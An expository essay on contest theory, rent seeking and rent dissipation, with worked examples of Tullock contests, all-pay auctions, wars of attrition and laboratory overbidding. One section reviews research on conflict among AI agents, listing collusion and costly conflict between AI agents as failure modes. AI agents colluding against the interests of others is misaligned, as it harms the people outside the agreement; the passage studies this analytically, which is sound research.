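# Conflict as appropriation: contest theory, rent dissipation and competition among AI agents

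## Conflict measured by effort spent on taking

Contest theory is the economic study of rivals who spend resources to win something and do not get those resources back. Suppose two farmers each have 100 hours of labour. An hour in the field yields a kilo of grain. An hour of raiding yields none, but it gives the raider a larger share of what the two have grown. If each farmer spends 25 hours raiding, together they harvest 150 kilos instead of 200. One economic definition of the amount of conflict between them is the share of their resources that goes into taking grain rather than growing it, whether or not anyone gets hurt or comes out ahead. Here that share is 50 hours out of 200, or a quarter.

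The definition covers much more than war. In *The Dark Side of the Force*, Jack Hirshleifer counts strikes, lawsuits and back-biting over promotions as conflict. He gives the analogy of a racer who can win by running faster or by tripping the opponent. Much ordinary competition is harder to classify. A shop that cuts its prices takes customers from the shop next door, but those customers are glad to pay less. The main doubt about the definition is whether measuring effort can distinguish this kind of rivalry from the farmers' raids.

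### The parts of a contest

A contest is a game in which each player spends effort that can't be recovered, and the efforts determine who gets a prize, written V, or how the players share it. The effort may be money, labour, weapons or time. Economists call the prize a rent when it is worth more than it cost to create. A clerk can print an import licence in a minute, so nearly all of the licence's value is rent.

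A rule called the contest success function turns the efforts into chances of winning. In the commonest version, which the economist Gordon Tullock used in 1980, a player who spends x₁ against a rival's x₂ wins with probability

p₁ = x₁ᵐ / (x₁ᵐ + x₂ᵐ).

The exponent m, the decisiveness of the contest, sets how strongly a lead in effort raises the chance of winning (some writers use the letter r, or call it effectiveness or the mass effect). If one side spends 30 units of effort and the other 10, the first side wins 75% of the time with m = 1, 90% with m = 2, and about 63% with m = ½. The formula can also describe a division of the prize, since a player who cares only about the average result is indifferent between a 75% chance of the whole prize and a certain 75% share of it.

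Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), in their survey *Economics of Conflict*, compare these functions to the production functions of ordinary economics, which turn labour and machines into goods. They also show that the formula can be derived by treating each side's performance as its effort multiplied by a random draw of luck. For one family of random draws the formula follows exactly, and a higher m means that luck matters less. But they knew of no empirical estimates of such functions, so m is an assumption in the models they review, and the predicted amount of conflict depends heavily on it.

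To predict how much effort the players make, economists look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing their own choice alone. Suppose that m = 1, so that a farmer's share of the harvest equals her share of the raiding. If both farmers raid for 25 hours, each takes home half of 150 kilos, or 75. If one of them moves ten more hours from the field to raiding, the harvest falls to 140 kilos but her share rises to 35/60, and she takes home nearly 82. Her neighbour has the same incentive, so 25 hours each is not an equilibrium. The only equilibrium is 50 hours each, which leaves 100 kilos to divide. Each farmer then gets 50 kilos, when she would have had 100 if neither had raided. This outcome is Pareto-inefficient, meaning that another feasible outcome would make someone better off and no one worse off.

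### From monopoly to guns

The modern literature grew out of a puzzle about monopoly. By the 1960s, economists had tried to measure the losses to society from monopolies and tariffs, and their estimates were tiny. Tullock (2008), in *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft*, a reprint of his 1967 paper, quotes Robert Mundell's warning that someone would conclude that economics no longer mattered unless economists re-examined their tools. Two estimates for monopoly in the United States were 0.07% and 0.01% of national product. They counted only the loss from trades that high prices prevented. They left out the extra money buyers paid the monopolist because it was a transfer, which one party loses and another gains, with nothing used up.

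Tullock replied that people spend real resources to get transfers. *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept* (Tullock, 2003) gives the example of a firm that spends $99 to drive out its rivals and then earns a monopoly profit of $100, so its accounts show a profit of $1. Judging the monopoly by that $1 leaves out the $99 spent to get it. In 1966, Harvey Leibenstein had explained low monopoly profits differently, arguing that firms sheltered from competition grow slack and let their costs rise. Low profits alone can't show which explanation is right, because they fit both. Tullock doubted that such firms grow slack, since an owner who keeps the profit has every reason to pursue it.

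He was mainly interested in firms that seek protection from governments, and he included theft because it shows the structure plainly. The thief invests in stealing, the victim invests in preventing it, and the goods merely change hands. Three journals rejected the paper, two on the grounds that the argument was wrong and one on the grounds that it was already well known. It was published in the new and obscure *Western Economic Journal*, where hardly anyone noticed it. Tollison (2012), in a survey of the field, treats it as the foundation.

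In *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974), Anne Krueger independently arrived at much the same theory and named it rent seeking. She also detailed how firms compete for import licences. Where a government allocates licences for imported materials in proportion to factory capacity, a firm with idle machines may still build more plant to get more licences. Where officials decide case by case, firms travel to the capital, move their offices there or hire the officials' relatives. Econlib's *Anne O. Krueger* recounts a purer case from her work on Turkey, in which exporters shipped stones, collected the export subsidy and dumped the stones overboard.

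Krueger also estimated that rents were 7.3% of India's national income in 1964, and that rents from import licences alone were about 15% of Turkey's national product in 1968. These figures measure the value of the prizes, which would equal the waste only if the competitors together spent as much as the prizes were worth and none of that spending was itself a transfer. Krueger thought the competition would be keen, but she conceded that its intensity was difficult, perhaps impossible, to observe. Her formal model is closer to the case of the farmers, because it divides a fixed supply of labour among agriculture, distribution and rent-seeking. The share of labour in rent-seeking is the kind of measure that conflict economists use.

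In these cases a government creates the prize, whereas the farmers fight over their own harvest, which shrinks as they fight. According to Garfinkel and Skaperdas, Trygve Haavelmo was the first economist to model this choice between producing and appropriating, in *A Study in the Theory of Economic Evolution* (1954), more than a decade before Tullock. He wanted to know why some regions are rich and others poor, and according to the University of Oslo's *Main research areas*, he rejected easy answers such as natural resources or skill. Haavelmo became famous for his work in econometrics, but Garfinkel and Skaperdas write that his model of appropriation had no discernible impact.

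They give most of the credit for the revival to Hirshleifer and Herschel Grossman. From 1988 Hirshleifer published versions of a model in which two sides divide their resources between weapons and goods and then contest the goods. He coined the phrase "technologies of conflict" for contest success functions, and compared those that depend on the ratio of the two efforts with those that depend on the difference. He also made the case for the whole enterprise. Vilfredo Pareto had observed that people put their efforts either into making goods or into appropriating goods that others have made, and Hirshleifer complained that economics had studied almost nothing but the making. Grossman's best-known refinement, with Kim in 1995, was to distinguish attack from defence by letting one side hold an advantage when the two are equally armed. (Hirshleifer credits Skogh and Stuart, in 1982, with apparently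 the first model containing both.)

Appropriation is effort that changes who gets a thing without adding to the amount there is. Garfinkel and Skaperdas include the effort people put into guarding their own output. One could object that a farmer who builds a fence takes nothing from anybody, and counting the fence can substantially increase the measured amount of conflict.

### Dissipation, appropriation and lost surplus

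Three quantities in this literature are easily confused. Rent dissipation, D, is the total effort spent on winning the prize divided by the value of the prize. The appropriation share, S, is the effort spent on appropriation divided by all the resources the players have. Unlike these two ratios, the loss of surplus is an amount, equal to the largest feasible total surplus minus the actual total surplus. Total surplus is the gains of everyone affected, including buyers and others outside the contest, minus all costs.

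Suppose two importers, each with resources of $200,000, compete for a single licence worth $100,000 to each. Each spends $20,000 on a bribe and $10,000 on trips to the capital. Both expenses are costs to the importer, who recovers neither if the rival gets the licence. Total effort is therefore $60,000, which makes D 0.6 ($60,000 of the $100,000 prize) and S 0.15 ($60,000 of the $400,000 in combined resources). But the official keeps the $40,000 in bribes, so the loss of surplus from the contest is only the $20,000 spent on travel.

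D, S and the loss of surplus can change independently. If the importers had been ten times richer and spent the same amount, S would have fallen to 0.015, but D and the loss would not have changed. If they had spent the same total on travel alone, with no bribes, the loss would have tripled without changing D or S. Any harm the import quota does to buyers also adds to the loss, but neither ratio includes it. Effort sometimes produces something useful too. Two laboratories racing for a prize may together spend its full value, so that D is 1, and still produce a vaccine worth many times what they spent.

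Krueger objected to treating bribes as harmless transfers because they make the official's job worth competing for. People collect degrees they would not otherwise want, or stay unemployed while they wait for an appointment. If candidates for the post spend a total of $30,000 this way, the loss in the example rises from $20,000 to $50,000, even though the importers' contest is unchanged. How much of a transfer is counted as waste therefore depends on how many of these successive contests are included.

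### Conflict as an outcome nobody wanted

The main rival definition in work on AI agents does not involve effort. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is hypothetical AI with broad abilities at or above human level), Jesse Clifton defines "costly conflict" as inefficiency after the fact, meaning that there is an outcome all the agents involved prefer to the one they got. The puzzle is then why rational agents would ever reach such an inefficient outcome.

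Clifton gives three main reasons, building on James Fearon's work on war. Agents may have private information about their strength or resolve that they cannot or will not reveal, so one side gambles that the other will give way. They may be unable to commit to a peaceful bargain, which is the farmers' problem. Or they may miscoordinate, for instance when each commits to a demand before learning that the other has made an incompatible one.

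In the examples so far, the two definitions mostly agree. Both farmers would prefer a truce. Both importers would prefer that the same firm get the licence without anyone spending money on travel, and the official would prefer this too if the bribe were slightly larger. The definitions disagree in extreme cases. If one agent cares only about harming the other, no outcome is better for both of them, so by Clifton's test their fight is not costly conflict, however much of their resources it consumes. Clifton thinks such pure spite is unlikely, though milder forms of it make ordinary conflict more likely. The opposite happens when two drivers crash because each expected the other to swerve. They spent almost nothing on appropriation, but the crash is costly conflict by Clifton's test because both would much rather have avoided it.

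*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a Cooperative AI Foundation report co-authored by Clifton, builds this idea into a classification of the ways groups of AI agents can fail. The classification depends on whether cooperation between the agents is desirable and how far their objectives coincide. When cooperation is desirable and the objectives are identical, failure is miscoordination. (Clifton's essay uses that word for one cause of conflict, so the terms do not quite match.) When cooperation is desirable and the objectives only partly overlap, failure is conflict, defined as any outcome off the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes at which nobody can gain without someone else losing. Hammond, Chan and colleagues acknowledge that others often use the word more narrowly. Their definition covers wars and lawsuits, and also an overfished lake, where S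 might be close to zero if one counts all fishing as production. When the objectives are completely opposed, there is no joint gain to miss, so the classification lists no failure for that case. When cooperation is undesirable and the agents cooperate anyway, the failure is collusion.

The choice of definition matters most for market competition. Two sellers who undercut each other would both prefer to keep their prices high, so if they are the only "agents involved", their price war is a costly conflict, even though it adds little to S because a price cut is mostly a transfer to buyers. If the buyers also count as agents, high prices are no longer an outcome everyone prefers. Hammond and colleagues reach a similar verdict by treating cooperation between sellers in markets as unwelcome, a judgement they have to make before they can classify anything.

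## The Tullock contest for a fixed prize

In Tullock's model, unlike in the farmers' contest, the prize keeps its value V however much the players spend. We can therefore calculate exactly how much of V the players spend competing for it, and what that amount depends on.

Suppose n players choose their efforts at the same time. Each unit of effort costs one unit of money, and every player cares only about his or her own average monetary gain. Player i's expected payoff is then

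V · xᵢᵐ / (x₁ᵐ + x₂ᵐ + … + xₙᵐ) − xᵢ,

which is the value of the prize times the chance of winning it, minus the effort.

### The equilibrium

A player gains by spending more as long as one extra unit of effort adds more than one unit to her expected winnings. Write T for the sum x₁ᵐ + … + xₙᵐ. Differentiating the first term of the payoff gives the value of an extra unit, and she stops where that value has fallen to 1:

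V · m · xᵢᵐ⁻¹ · (T − xᵢᵐ) / T² = 1.

Since the players are identical, look for an equilibrium in which they all spend the same amount x. Then T = n·xᵐ, and T − xᵢᵐ = (n−1)·xᵐ. Most of the powers of x cancel, and the condition becomes m(n−1)V/(n²x) = 1, so

x = m(n−1)V / n².

Together the players spend n times this, and dividing by V gives rent dissipation:

D = m(n−1) / n.

Each player wins with probability 1/n, so its expected payoff is V/n − x, which equals V[n − m(n−1)]/n². The table lists this payoff for a prize of 100.

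| Players | m | Effort of each | Total effort | D | Average gain of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | ½ | 12.5 | 25 | 0.25 | 37.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 25 | 50 | 0.5 | 25 |
| 3 | 1 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 0.67 | 11.1 |
| 10 | 1 | 9 | 90 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 50 | 100 | 1 | 0 |

Corchón proves in *The theory of contests* that this equilibrium is the only one when m is at most 1. When m is above 1, the first units of effort add very little to the chance of winning, so a player's payoff falls before it rises, and the condition could pick out a level of effort that is worse than staying out. A player who stays out gets zero, so the expected payoff in equilibrium must be at least zero, which requires m to be no more than n/(n−1). That limit is 2 for two players, 1.5 for three and about 1.11 for ten.

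The last row of the table is exactly at the limit. Against a rival who spends 50, a player who also spends 50 wins half the time and breaks even. If she spends 25, she wins only 20% of the time and loses 5 on average. If she spends 75, she wins 69% of the time and loses nearly 6 on average. Her only other way to break even is to spend nothing. For higher m, the players can no longer all settle on one predictable effort and have to randomise. As m grows without bound, the contest approaches one in which the highest effort always wins.

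### What D depends on

The formula for D has no term for greed or hostility. D ranges from 0.25 to 1 across the table, even though the players have the same motives in every row. It rises when there are more players, although each of them spends less, and when the rule is more decisive. As the number of players grows, D approaches m (for m up to 1), so a contest with m = ½ never uses up more than half the prize.

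This makes D hard to interpret on its own. D was 0.6 for the two importers in the earlier example. The formula predicts that value for two players if m is 1.2. If m is 1, it predicts 0.5, and the importers have overspent by a fifth. An observer who doesn't know m can't tell which explanation is right.

Sometimes a third party chooses m. An employer who runs a sales competition may want as much effort as possible, and can make the contest more or less decisive by watching the results more or less closely. Having to compete for entrants need not make designers choose a lower m, even though a lower m leaves entrants more of the prize. In *From Monopoly to Competition*, Deng, Gafni and colleagues (2021) showed that when competing designers must each give the whole prize to one winner and can adjust only m, any choice of 2 or more is an equilibrium. The resulting level of D therefore depends on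 what the designers want as well as on the contestants.

### Costs, entry and the size of the prize

Each additional unit of effort often costs more than the last, as when the tenth hour of lobbying in a day costs more than the first. Economists call such costs convex. Suppose effort x costs xᵝ, with β greater than 1. The marginal cost is then βxᵝ⁻¹, and setting it equal to the marginal gain m(n−1)V/(n²x) shows that each player's outlay is m(n−1)V/(βn²). Measured in outlays, D is therefore m(n−1)/(βn). With two players, m = 1 and β = 2, it is 0.25 instead of 0.5. Convex costs reduce outlays in the same way as a less decisive contest, so an observer who sees only outlays can't tell the two apart.

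In all of these formulas V cancels out of D, so doubling the prize doubles spending and leaves the share used up unchanged. But a larger prize also attracts more players. Corchón lets people choose between entering the contest and doing productive work that earns a fixed amount. With m = 1 each contestant's average gain is V/n², so people enter until V/n² falls to what work pays. If the prize is 100 and work pays 4, five people enter and D is 0.8. If the prize rises to 400, ten enter and D is 0.9. The result is the same if the prize stays at 100 and the pay for work falls to 1.

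Even 0.9 understates the loss in this last case. The ten contestants spend 90 and keep 10 between them, but they have given up work that would have earned them 10, so their effort and lost earnings add up to the whole prize. Under free entry, this holds for any prize and any wage, if we ignore that the number of entrants must be whole.

Whether V leaves D unchanged also depends on the form of the success function. Azrieli and Chambers (2024), in *Success functions in large contests*, model contests with so many entrants that no one of them affects the result, such as a national competition for research grants. Each entrant's performance combines effort and luck, and the organiser sets a cutoff so that a fixed fraction of entrants win. Suppose half of them win, and performance is effort plus a random amount with a bell-shaped (logistic) distribution of scale 10. Let an effort of e cost e²/2.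 If each prize is worth 100, an extra unit of effort raises the chance of winning by 2.5 percentage points, so everyone chooses an effort of 2.5, at a cost of about 3.1. Prizes average 50 per entrant, so D is about 0.06. If each prize is worth 200, effort doubles, its cost quadruples, and D doubles to about 0.13. Under Tullock's formula with the same effort costs, D would be the same for both prizes.

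Azrieli and Chambers also identify a property that any contest of this type must have and that researchers could check in grant data. If a tougher field of rivals lowers the chances of an entrant at one level of effort, it must lower them at every other level too.

### Moving in turn

*Optimal sequential contests* (Hinnosaar, 2018) drops the assumption, used so far, that players can't see what the others spend. In its main case, m is 1 and the players move one after another, each seeing the total that earlier players have spent.

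With two players, spending is the same whether they move in turn or simultaneously, so moving first gives no advantage. If the prize is 100 and a rival spends y, the best reply is to spend 10√y − y, which reaches its maximum of 25 when y = 25. The slope is zero at that maximum, so a first mover who spends slightly more or less than 25 barely changes what the second player spends.

With three players, by contrast, each player in the simultaneous contest faces rivals who together spend 44. This is beyond the peak of the curve, so extra effort by one player makes the others cut back. A player whom others can see therefore has an additional reason to spend. Trying to work out how much by substituting the last player's best reply into the earlier players' problems soon produces unmanageable expressions. Hinnosaar instead works with the inverse, which is the amount earlier players must have spent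 for the final total to equal a given level X.

Set the prize to 1. If the last player behaves optimally, the first two must have spent X² for the total to be X. The second player can thus choose the final total by bringing the running sum to X². If X₁ is what the first player spent, the second player's payoff is (X² − X₁)(1/X − 1), which is highest where X₁ = X²(2X − 1). The first player then chooses X to maximise X²(2X − 1)(1/X − 1), and the condition for a maximum is

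6X² − 6X + 1 = 0.

The relevant solution is X = ½ + 1/(2√3), or about 0.789. This gives D = 0.79, compared with 0.67 when the same three players move simultaneously.

For a prize of 100, the first, second and third movers spend about 36, 26 and 17, and keep about 9.6, 7.0 and 4.5 on average. Because the earlier movers spend more to discourage the later ones, all three keep less than the 11.1 that each would have kept in the simultaneous contest.

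The effect grows quickly with the number of players. Five players moving in sequence spend more in total than 24 moving at once, and 14 moving in sequence spend more than 16,000 moving at once. Hinnosaar shows that with three or more players, any additional disclosure raises total effort. A regulator who wants to limit wasteful lobbying therefore has a reason not to publish what each firm has spent before the next one decides. If the effort is research that society wants, the same result favours a public leaderboard. Each player in the model acts only once, though, while real lobbyists can spend more later.

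### Many battles in a row

Wars, primary elections and lawsuits with appeals consist of a series of contests, and a player who has fallen behind may stop trying. Even in a single contest, unequal stakes reduce total effort. When m = 1 and two players value the prize at V₁ and V₂, the first spends V₁²V₂/(V₁+V₂)² and the second spends V₁V₂²/(V₁+V₂)². If the values are 100 and 50, the players spend 22.2 and 11.1, or 33.3 in total. If both players valued the prize at 75, they would spend 37.5 in total.

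A series of battles can create unequal stakes between players who start out equal. Suppose two players compete in a best-of-three contest for a prize of 100, with m = 1 in each battle. If each wins one battle, the decider is the ordinary two-player contest, in which each spends 25 and keeps 25 on average. In the second battle, the leader gets 100 by winning and a position worth 25 by losing, so he has 75 at stake. The other player has only 25 at stake, because winning only takes him to the decider. By the formula for unequal stakes, the leader spends 14.1 and the laggard 4.7. Given what each position is worth after the first battle, each player spends 16.4 on that battle. The expected total over the series is 64, so D is 0.64. This is more than the 50 spent in a single battle, but most of the effort goes into the first battle and the decider, which takes place only a quarter of the time.

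This falling-off is the discouragement effect. Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests*, examine how much it restrains spending when a contest can go on for a very long time. They consider two players and almost any rule for deciding the final winner from the record of battles. They first show that with m = 1 in each battle, D is always below 1 − (¼)ᴸ, where L is the smallest number of battles that can settle the contest. For the best of three, this upper bound is 0.94, well above the actual 0.64.

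Although this ceiling approaches 1 as L grows, D does not approach 1 in many long contests. In a tug-of-war, where the winner is the first to lead by a set number of battles, D stays below a fixed level less than 1 however large the required lead. A player who gets far enough ahead becomes almost certain to win, even far from the finish, because the other has given up. Best-of-many contests have a similar limit. Deng and colleagues trace both limits to the fact that only the number of wins on each side matters, not their order. An early win therefore counts as much at the end as it did at the beginning, so a lucky start can turn into a lasting advantage.

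If the prize instead goes to the first player to win K battles in a row, a single loss erases the leader's streak. The trailing player therefore always has a reason to keep fighting, and D approaches 1 as K grows.

Their general condition for almost full dissipation is that dominance must be temporary. More precisely, with a probability close to 1, each of the two players must at some point before the end reach a position that is worth almost nothing to him. A player's prospects at the start can't be worth more than the average of his prospects later, since he has to spend effort to get there. So if he is almost sure to pass through a nearly hopeless position, his prospects are nearly worthless from the start. When that is true of both players, they keep almost none of the prize's value and spend the rest on effort. Deng and colleagues also prove the converse, that no contest between two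 players comes close to D = 1 without such reversals.

One example is a market in which new technology repeatedly gives challengers a chance to displace the leading firm. The leader has an advantage each time, but over enough rounds it will probably lose its place. The rivalry uses up nearly all of the prize's value, even though one firm is comfortably ahead at almost any moment.

### What people do in the laboratory

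These results assume players who calculate correctly and care only about money. They are hard to test outside the laboratory, because researchers can usually see how well contestants performed but not how hard they tried. In an experiment, subjects receive some money, choose how much of it to spend on a contest, and lose what they spend. *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) surveys 30 such studies of the case m = 1, known as the lottery contest because effort works like buying tickets. In the first, by Millner and Pratt in 1989, pairs of subjects competed for $8 and spent significantly more than the equilibrium effort of $2 each.

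Of the 30 later studies, 28 also found statistically significant overspending, ranging from 10% to 256% above the equilibrium effort. The median excess was 72%. That would raise D from 0.5 to 0.86 for two players and from 0.75 to 1.29 for four, which means that four players would together spend more than the prize is worth. In several studies the subjects did lose money on average.

Sheremeta found that the excess was greater in experiments with more players and in those that gave subjects more money to spend relative to the prize. His estimates imply an excess of only about 22% for two players who each receive an amount equal to the prize. *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments* (Chowdhury and Marini, 2024) reports that, in the pooled data from these 30 experiments, the excess first rises and then falls as subjects get more money to spend relative to the prize.

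The simplest explanation for the excess is that people make mistakes, and the rules leave more room to spend too much than too little. In one of Sheremeta's own experiments, four players competed for a prize of 120, for which the equilibrium effort is 22.5. Subjects who could spend up to 60 spent 29.3 on average, and those who could spend up to 40 spent 21.0. Random choices would have averaged 30 and 20. The two studies in the survey that found no significant excess both had low spending limits. However, subjects with more money may simply be more willing to spend it. Mistakes can also explain why the excess grows with the number of players, because equilibrium effort falls as players are added while random effort does not. Lim and colleagues, whom Sheremeta cites, found an excess of 30% with two players, 61% with four and 230% with nine.

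Sheremeta thinks mistaken beliefs about rivals are a less likely cause of overspending, because the best reply to any rival effort other than the equilibrium one is to spend less than the equilibrium effort. This is true for two players, whose best-reply curve peaks at the equilibrium, but not for four. With a prize of 120, a player who expects the other three to spend a total of 30 should spend 30, which is more than the equilibrium effort of 22.5. His stronger evidence is that subjects also overspend when they can see their opponent's effort before choosing their own.

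Another explanation is that people enjoy winning. At the end of a different experiment, Sheremeta asked subjects to compete for a prize of zero, and more than 40% still paid to enter. Those who spent more on the zero prize also tended to spend more on the real one, with a correlation of 0.31. Some of them may have been confused, or may have felt that the experimenter expected them to bid. But if winning is worth w in addition to the money, equilibrium effort is (n−1)(V+w)/n², and a w of 0.72V would produce the median excess exactly. For four players, dividing total effort by V then gives a D of 1.29, while dividing it by V+w gives 0.75. Whether the players wasted more than the prize or spent a reasonable amount depends on w, which the experimenter can't observe directly.

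Some subjects also seem to want to earn more than the others, which is closer to what most people mean by hostility. Mago and colleagues fitted a model with both motives to their data and classified 67% of subjects as seeking a higher relative payoff and 51% as enjoying winning. Sheremeta (2018), in *Experimental Research on Contests*, adds impulsivity as a factor, measured by a short test of whether people override a tempting wrong answer.

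Two other familiar biases explain overspending less well. People tend to overrate small probabilities and underrate large ones. This can explain slight overspending in contests with 15 players, but with two players it predicts an effort of 0.13V, about half the equilibrium level. Aversion to risk or to losses also generally predicts too little spending, although it helps explain why some subjects spend less than others.

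Players have little incentive to get the answer right. With four players and a prize of 100, someone who doubles the equilibrium effort of 18.75 still earns 2.5 on average instead of 6.25, and the randomness of the lottery makes the difference hard to notice. When experimenters divide the prize in proportion to effort instead of awarding it by lottery, spending moves closer to the prediction, which is the same for both versions. But the proportional version both gives clearer feedback and removes the single winner, so the result doesn't show whether confusion or the pleasure of winning causes the overspending.

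The theory is better at predicting the direction of changes. Sheremeta's later review reports that total effort rises with the prize and does not fall as players are added. Effort falls when luck matters more or when the players are unequal, much as the models predict. The evidence on moving first is mixed, because second movers often try to even up the chances of winning rather than maximise their own gain.

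Experimenters can also change spending while holding n and m fixed. Subjects spend less when they have earned their money beforehand than when they received it as a gift, and they also spend less when they are shown photographs of one another. When two contestants can talk before they choose, they usually agree to spend close to nothing. Many contestants decide the prize by a coin toss if given the option, in some cases even when one of them is stronger or the result is not binding.

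## The all-pay auction, where the highest effort always wins

In an all-pay auction, each player submits a bid, the highest bid wins the prize, and everyone pays what they bid, including the losers. Players who tie for the highest bid have equal chances. A player who bids 49 against a rival's 51 always loses, whereas under Tullock's formula with m = 1 she would win 49% of the time. A bid can be any effort that the players can't recover. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996), in *The all-pay auction with complete information*, mention lobbying, research races, political campaigns and competition for promotion. The rule suits prizes that go whole to one side, such as the site of a new government facility, but it poorly describes a tariff that politicians set as a compromise between two lobbies.

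### Why the players must be unpredictable

When two players compete for a prize worth 100 to each, no pair of fixed bids is an equilibrium. If both bid 40, either could bid 41 and win for certain instead of half the time. If one bids 41 and the other 40, the lower bidder pays 40 and wins nothing, so she would do better bidding 42 or zero. If she bids zero, her rival could cut his bid to 1 and still win, but then she could win with 2.

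Hillman and Samet (1987) show in *Dissipation of contestable rents by small numbers of contenders* that the same holds for any number of players. A positive bid below the highest one is wasted, so in an equilibrium all positive bids would have to be equal. But players who tie would each rather bid slightly more, and a player who makes the only positive bid would rather bid slightly less. If everyone bids zero, any player can win with a tiny bid.

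There is, however, an equilibrium in which the players choose their bids at random. Write F(x) for the probability that the rival bids less than x. A bid of x then earns, on average,

V · F(x) − x.

A player is willing to mix several bids only if they all earn the same, so this expression must be constant across the bids she uses. Neither player can use any one positive bid too often, because the other would respond by bidding just above it. The lowest bids in the mix therefore almost never win. They must be close to zero, since otherwise they would lose money, and so they earn about zero. Every other bid in the mix must then earn zero as well, which gives

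F(x) = x/V.

Each player is equally likely to bid any amount between 0 and V. With a prize of 100, a bid of 30 wins 30% of the time, so it brings in 30 on average and costs 30. A bid of 80 also breaks even. The average bid is 50, so the two players together spend 100 on average and expect to gain nothing. D averages 1, compared with 0.5 for two players in a Tullock contest with m = 1.

Baye, Kovenock and De Vries, in *The incidence of overdissipation in rent-seeking contests*, cite a result by Che and Gale that the same spread of bids arises without deliberate randomising if each player has a limited budget and doesn't know how large the other's is. This makes the randomness easier to accept, since lobbyists don't set their budgets at random.

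With n equal players, a bid must beat n−1 rivals, so F(x)ⁿ⁻¹ must equal x/V. Hillman and Samet show that each player's average bid is then V/n, so total spending again averages V. But the pattern of bids changes a great deal. With ten players and a prize of 100, half of all bids are below 0.2, because a moderate bid has little chance of beating nine others. A few large bids bring the average up to 10. Baye and colleagues found a continuum of further equilibria with three or more equal players, in which some players bid zero some or all of the time. Total spending averages V in all of them.

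This mattered for estimates of waste like Krueger's, which assumed keen competition for the rents. Franklin Fisher objected that only a few insiders may be able to compete, but under the all-pay rule two insiders are enough to produce that competition.

Hillman and Samet also show when total spending averages less than the value of the prize. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and the smallest permitted bid is 20. Each of two players then stays out 20% of the time, so in 4% of contests nobody bids and nobody gets the prize. Total spending averages 96, which is also the average value of the prizes awarded. With very many players, average total spending falls towards 80.

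Players who dislike risk also spend less. If two players would each accept a sure 38 in place of a coin toss for 100, and their attitude to such gambles doesn't depend on how much they have, the formula gives total spending of about 84.

### One contest and the average of many

Although D averages 1, it can be anything from 0 to 2 in a single contest between two equal players. If one bids 80 and the other 70, they spend 150 on a prize worth 100. The winner gains 20 and the loser loses 70. Neither made a mistake, since each chose a bid that breaks even on average and neither knew the other's bid. Baye and colleagues calculate that total spending exceeds the prize in half of all contests between two players, and that this share falls to 44% as the number of players grows.

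In equilibrium, total spending can't on average exceed the highest value any player places on the prize. A player who expects to lose money can bid zero instead, so each player's average spending is at most the average value of what that player wins. Adding this up over the players gives the bound. *Extractive Contest Design* (Kawamori, 2020) proves it for equilibria in fixed efforts under any rule for choosing the winner, and the same argument applies to average spending when players randomize their efforts.

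We can therefore learn very little about the players from one contest. The standard deviation of D for two equal players is about 0.41, so a value of 1.4 is unremarkable. We would need to average over roughly a hundred contests to distinguish normal bidding from overspending of 10%. The lottery contest doesn't have this problem, because each player's equilibrium effort is fixed, so D should be the same every time.

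People seem to overspend in all-pay auctions too. *Evolutionary equilibrium in contests* cites several experiments in which total spending exceeded the prize. It also notes that the bound can fail in evolutionary models with a small population, where survival depends on doing better than others. A player then gains from a rival's loss, and avoiding its own losses is no longer enough to survive.

### Very decisive Tullock contests

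The all-pay auction is the limit of Tullock's contest as m grows. With efforts of 51 and 49, the higher effort wins 60% of the time if m = 10 and 98% if m = 100.

For two players, the formula D = m(n−1)/n would give 1.5 at m = 3, with each player spending 75. Tullock published examples of this kind in 1980 and later wrote that the result had astonished him. When MBA students played the game with m = 3 and did not overspend on average, he concluded that they were calculating badly. But the examples were not equilibria, because m = 3 is above the limit of 2, where two players only break even.

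*The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1994) shows that both players randomise their spending when m, written R in the paper, is above 2. Spending still can't exceed the prize on average. Kawamori credits Alcalde and Dahm with showing that, under a broad class of rules, there is an equilibrium that uses up the whole prize when the two highest valuations are equal. For two equal players, D reaches 1 at m = 2 and stays there as the contest becomes more decisive, though the amount spent varies differently from one contest to the next.

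### Wars of attrition

In a war of attrition, two players keep spending until one gives up, so both pay the loser's bid. Amann and Leininger (1996) note that biologists use this model to describe animals that try to outlast each other, and economists use it to describe firms waiting for a rival to leave a market.

Suppose two players each spend 1 a day on a contest for a prize of 100. Staying another day is worthwhile only if the rival has at least a 1% chance of quitting that day. In the symmetric equilibrium each player quits with a probability of about 1% a day, the contest lasts about 50 days on average, and the two together spend 100. D again averages 1, but it now has no upper limit. Total spending exceeds 200 in about one contest in seven, and then each player has spent more than the prize is worth. Hillman and Samet suggest using such overspending to tell the two games apart, since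 nobody in their auction bids more than V.

The war of attrition also has equilibria with no fighting. If one player is sure to stay for at least 100 days, the other does best to leave at once, and the first spends nothing. The same two players under the same rules can therefore produce an average D of 1 or 0, depending only on what they expect of each other.

### When one player values the prize more

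Suppose the prize in an all-pay auction is worth 100 to one player and 50 to the other. Baye and colleagues credit the solution to Hillman and Riley's *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers* (1989).

The weaker player never bids more than 50. The stronger player can therefore win for certain by bidding just over 50, which leaves her almost 50, so she won't accept a lower average gain. Her small bids earn that much only if they win about half the time, so the weaker player must often bid zero. A bid of zero earns him nothing, so his other bids must also earn nothing on average. Her bids must therefore range up to 50, because if she never bid above 40, he could bid 41 and make a profit of 9. A bid of 50 wins for certain and gains her 50, so every other bid in her mix must also gain her 50 on average.

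These two average gains determine both players' behaviour. For the weaker player to break even at every bid x, the probability that the stronger one bids less than x must be x/50, so she is equally likely to bid any amount from 0 to 50. Her gain of 50 requires

100 · F(x) − x = 50,

where F(x) is now the probability that he bids less than x. This gives F(x) = (50 + x)/100. He bids zero half the time, and otherwise he is equally likely to bid any amount up to 50.

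Her average bid is 25 and his is 12.5. He bids in half the contests and wins half of those, so he wins a quarter of all contests. She gains 0.75 × 100 − 25 = 50 on average, and he gains 0.25 × 50 − 12.5 = 0.

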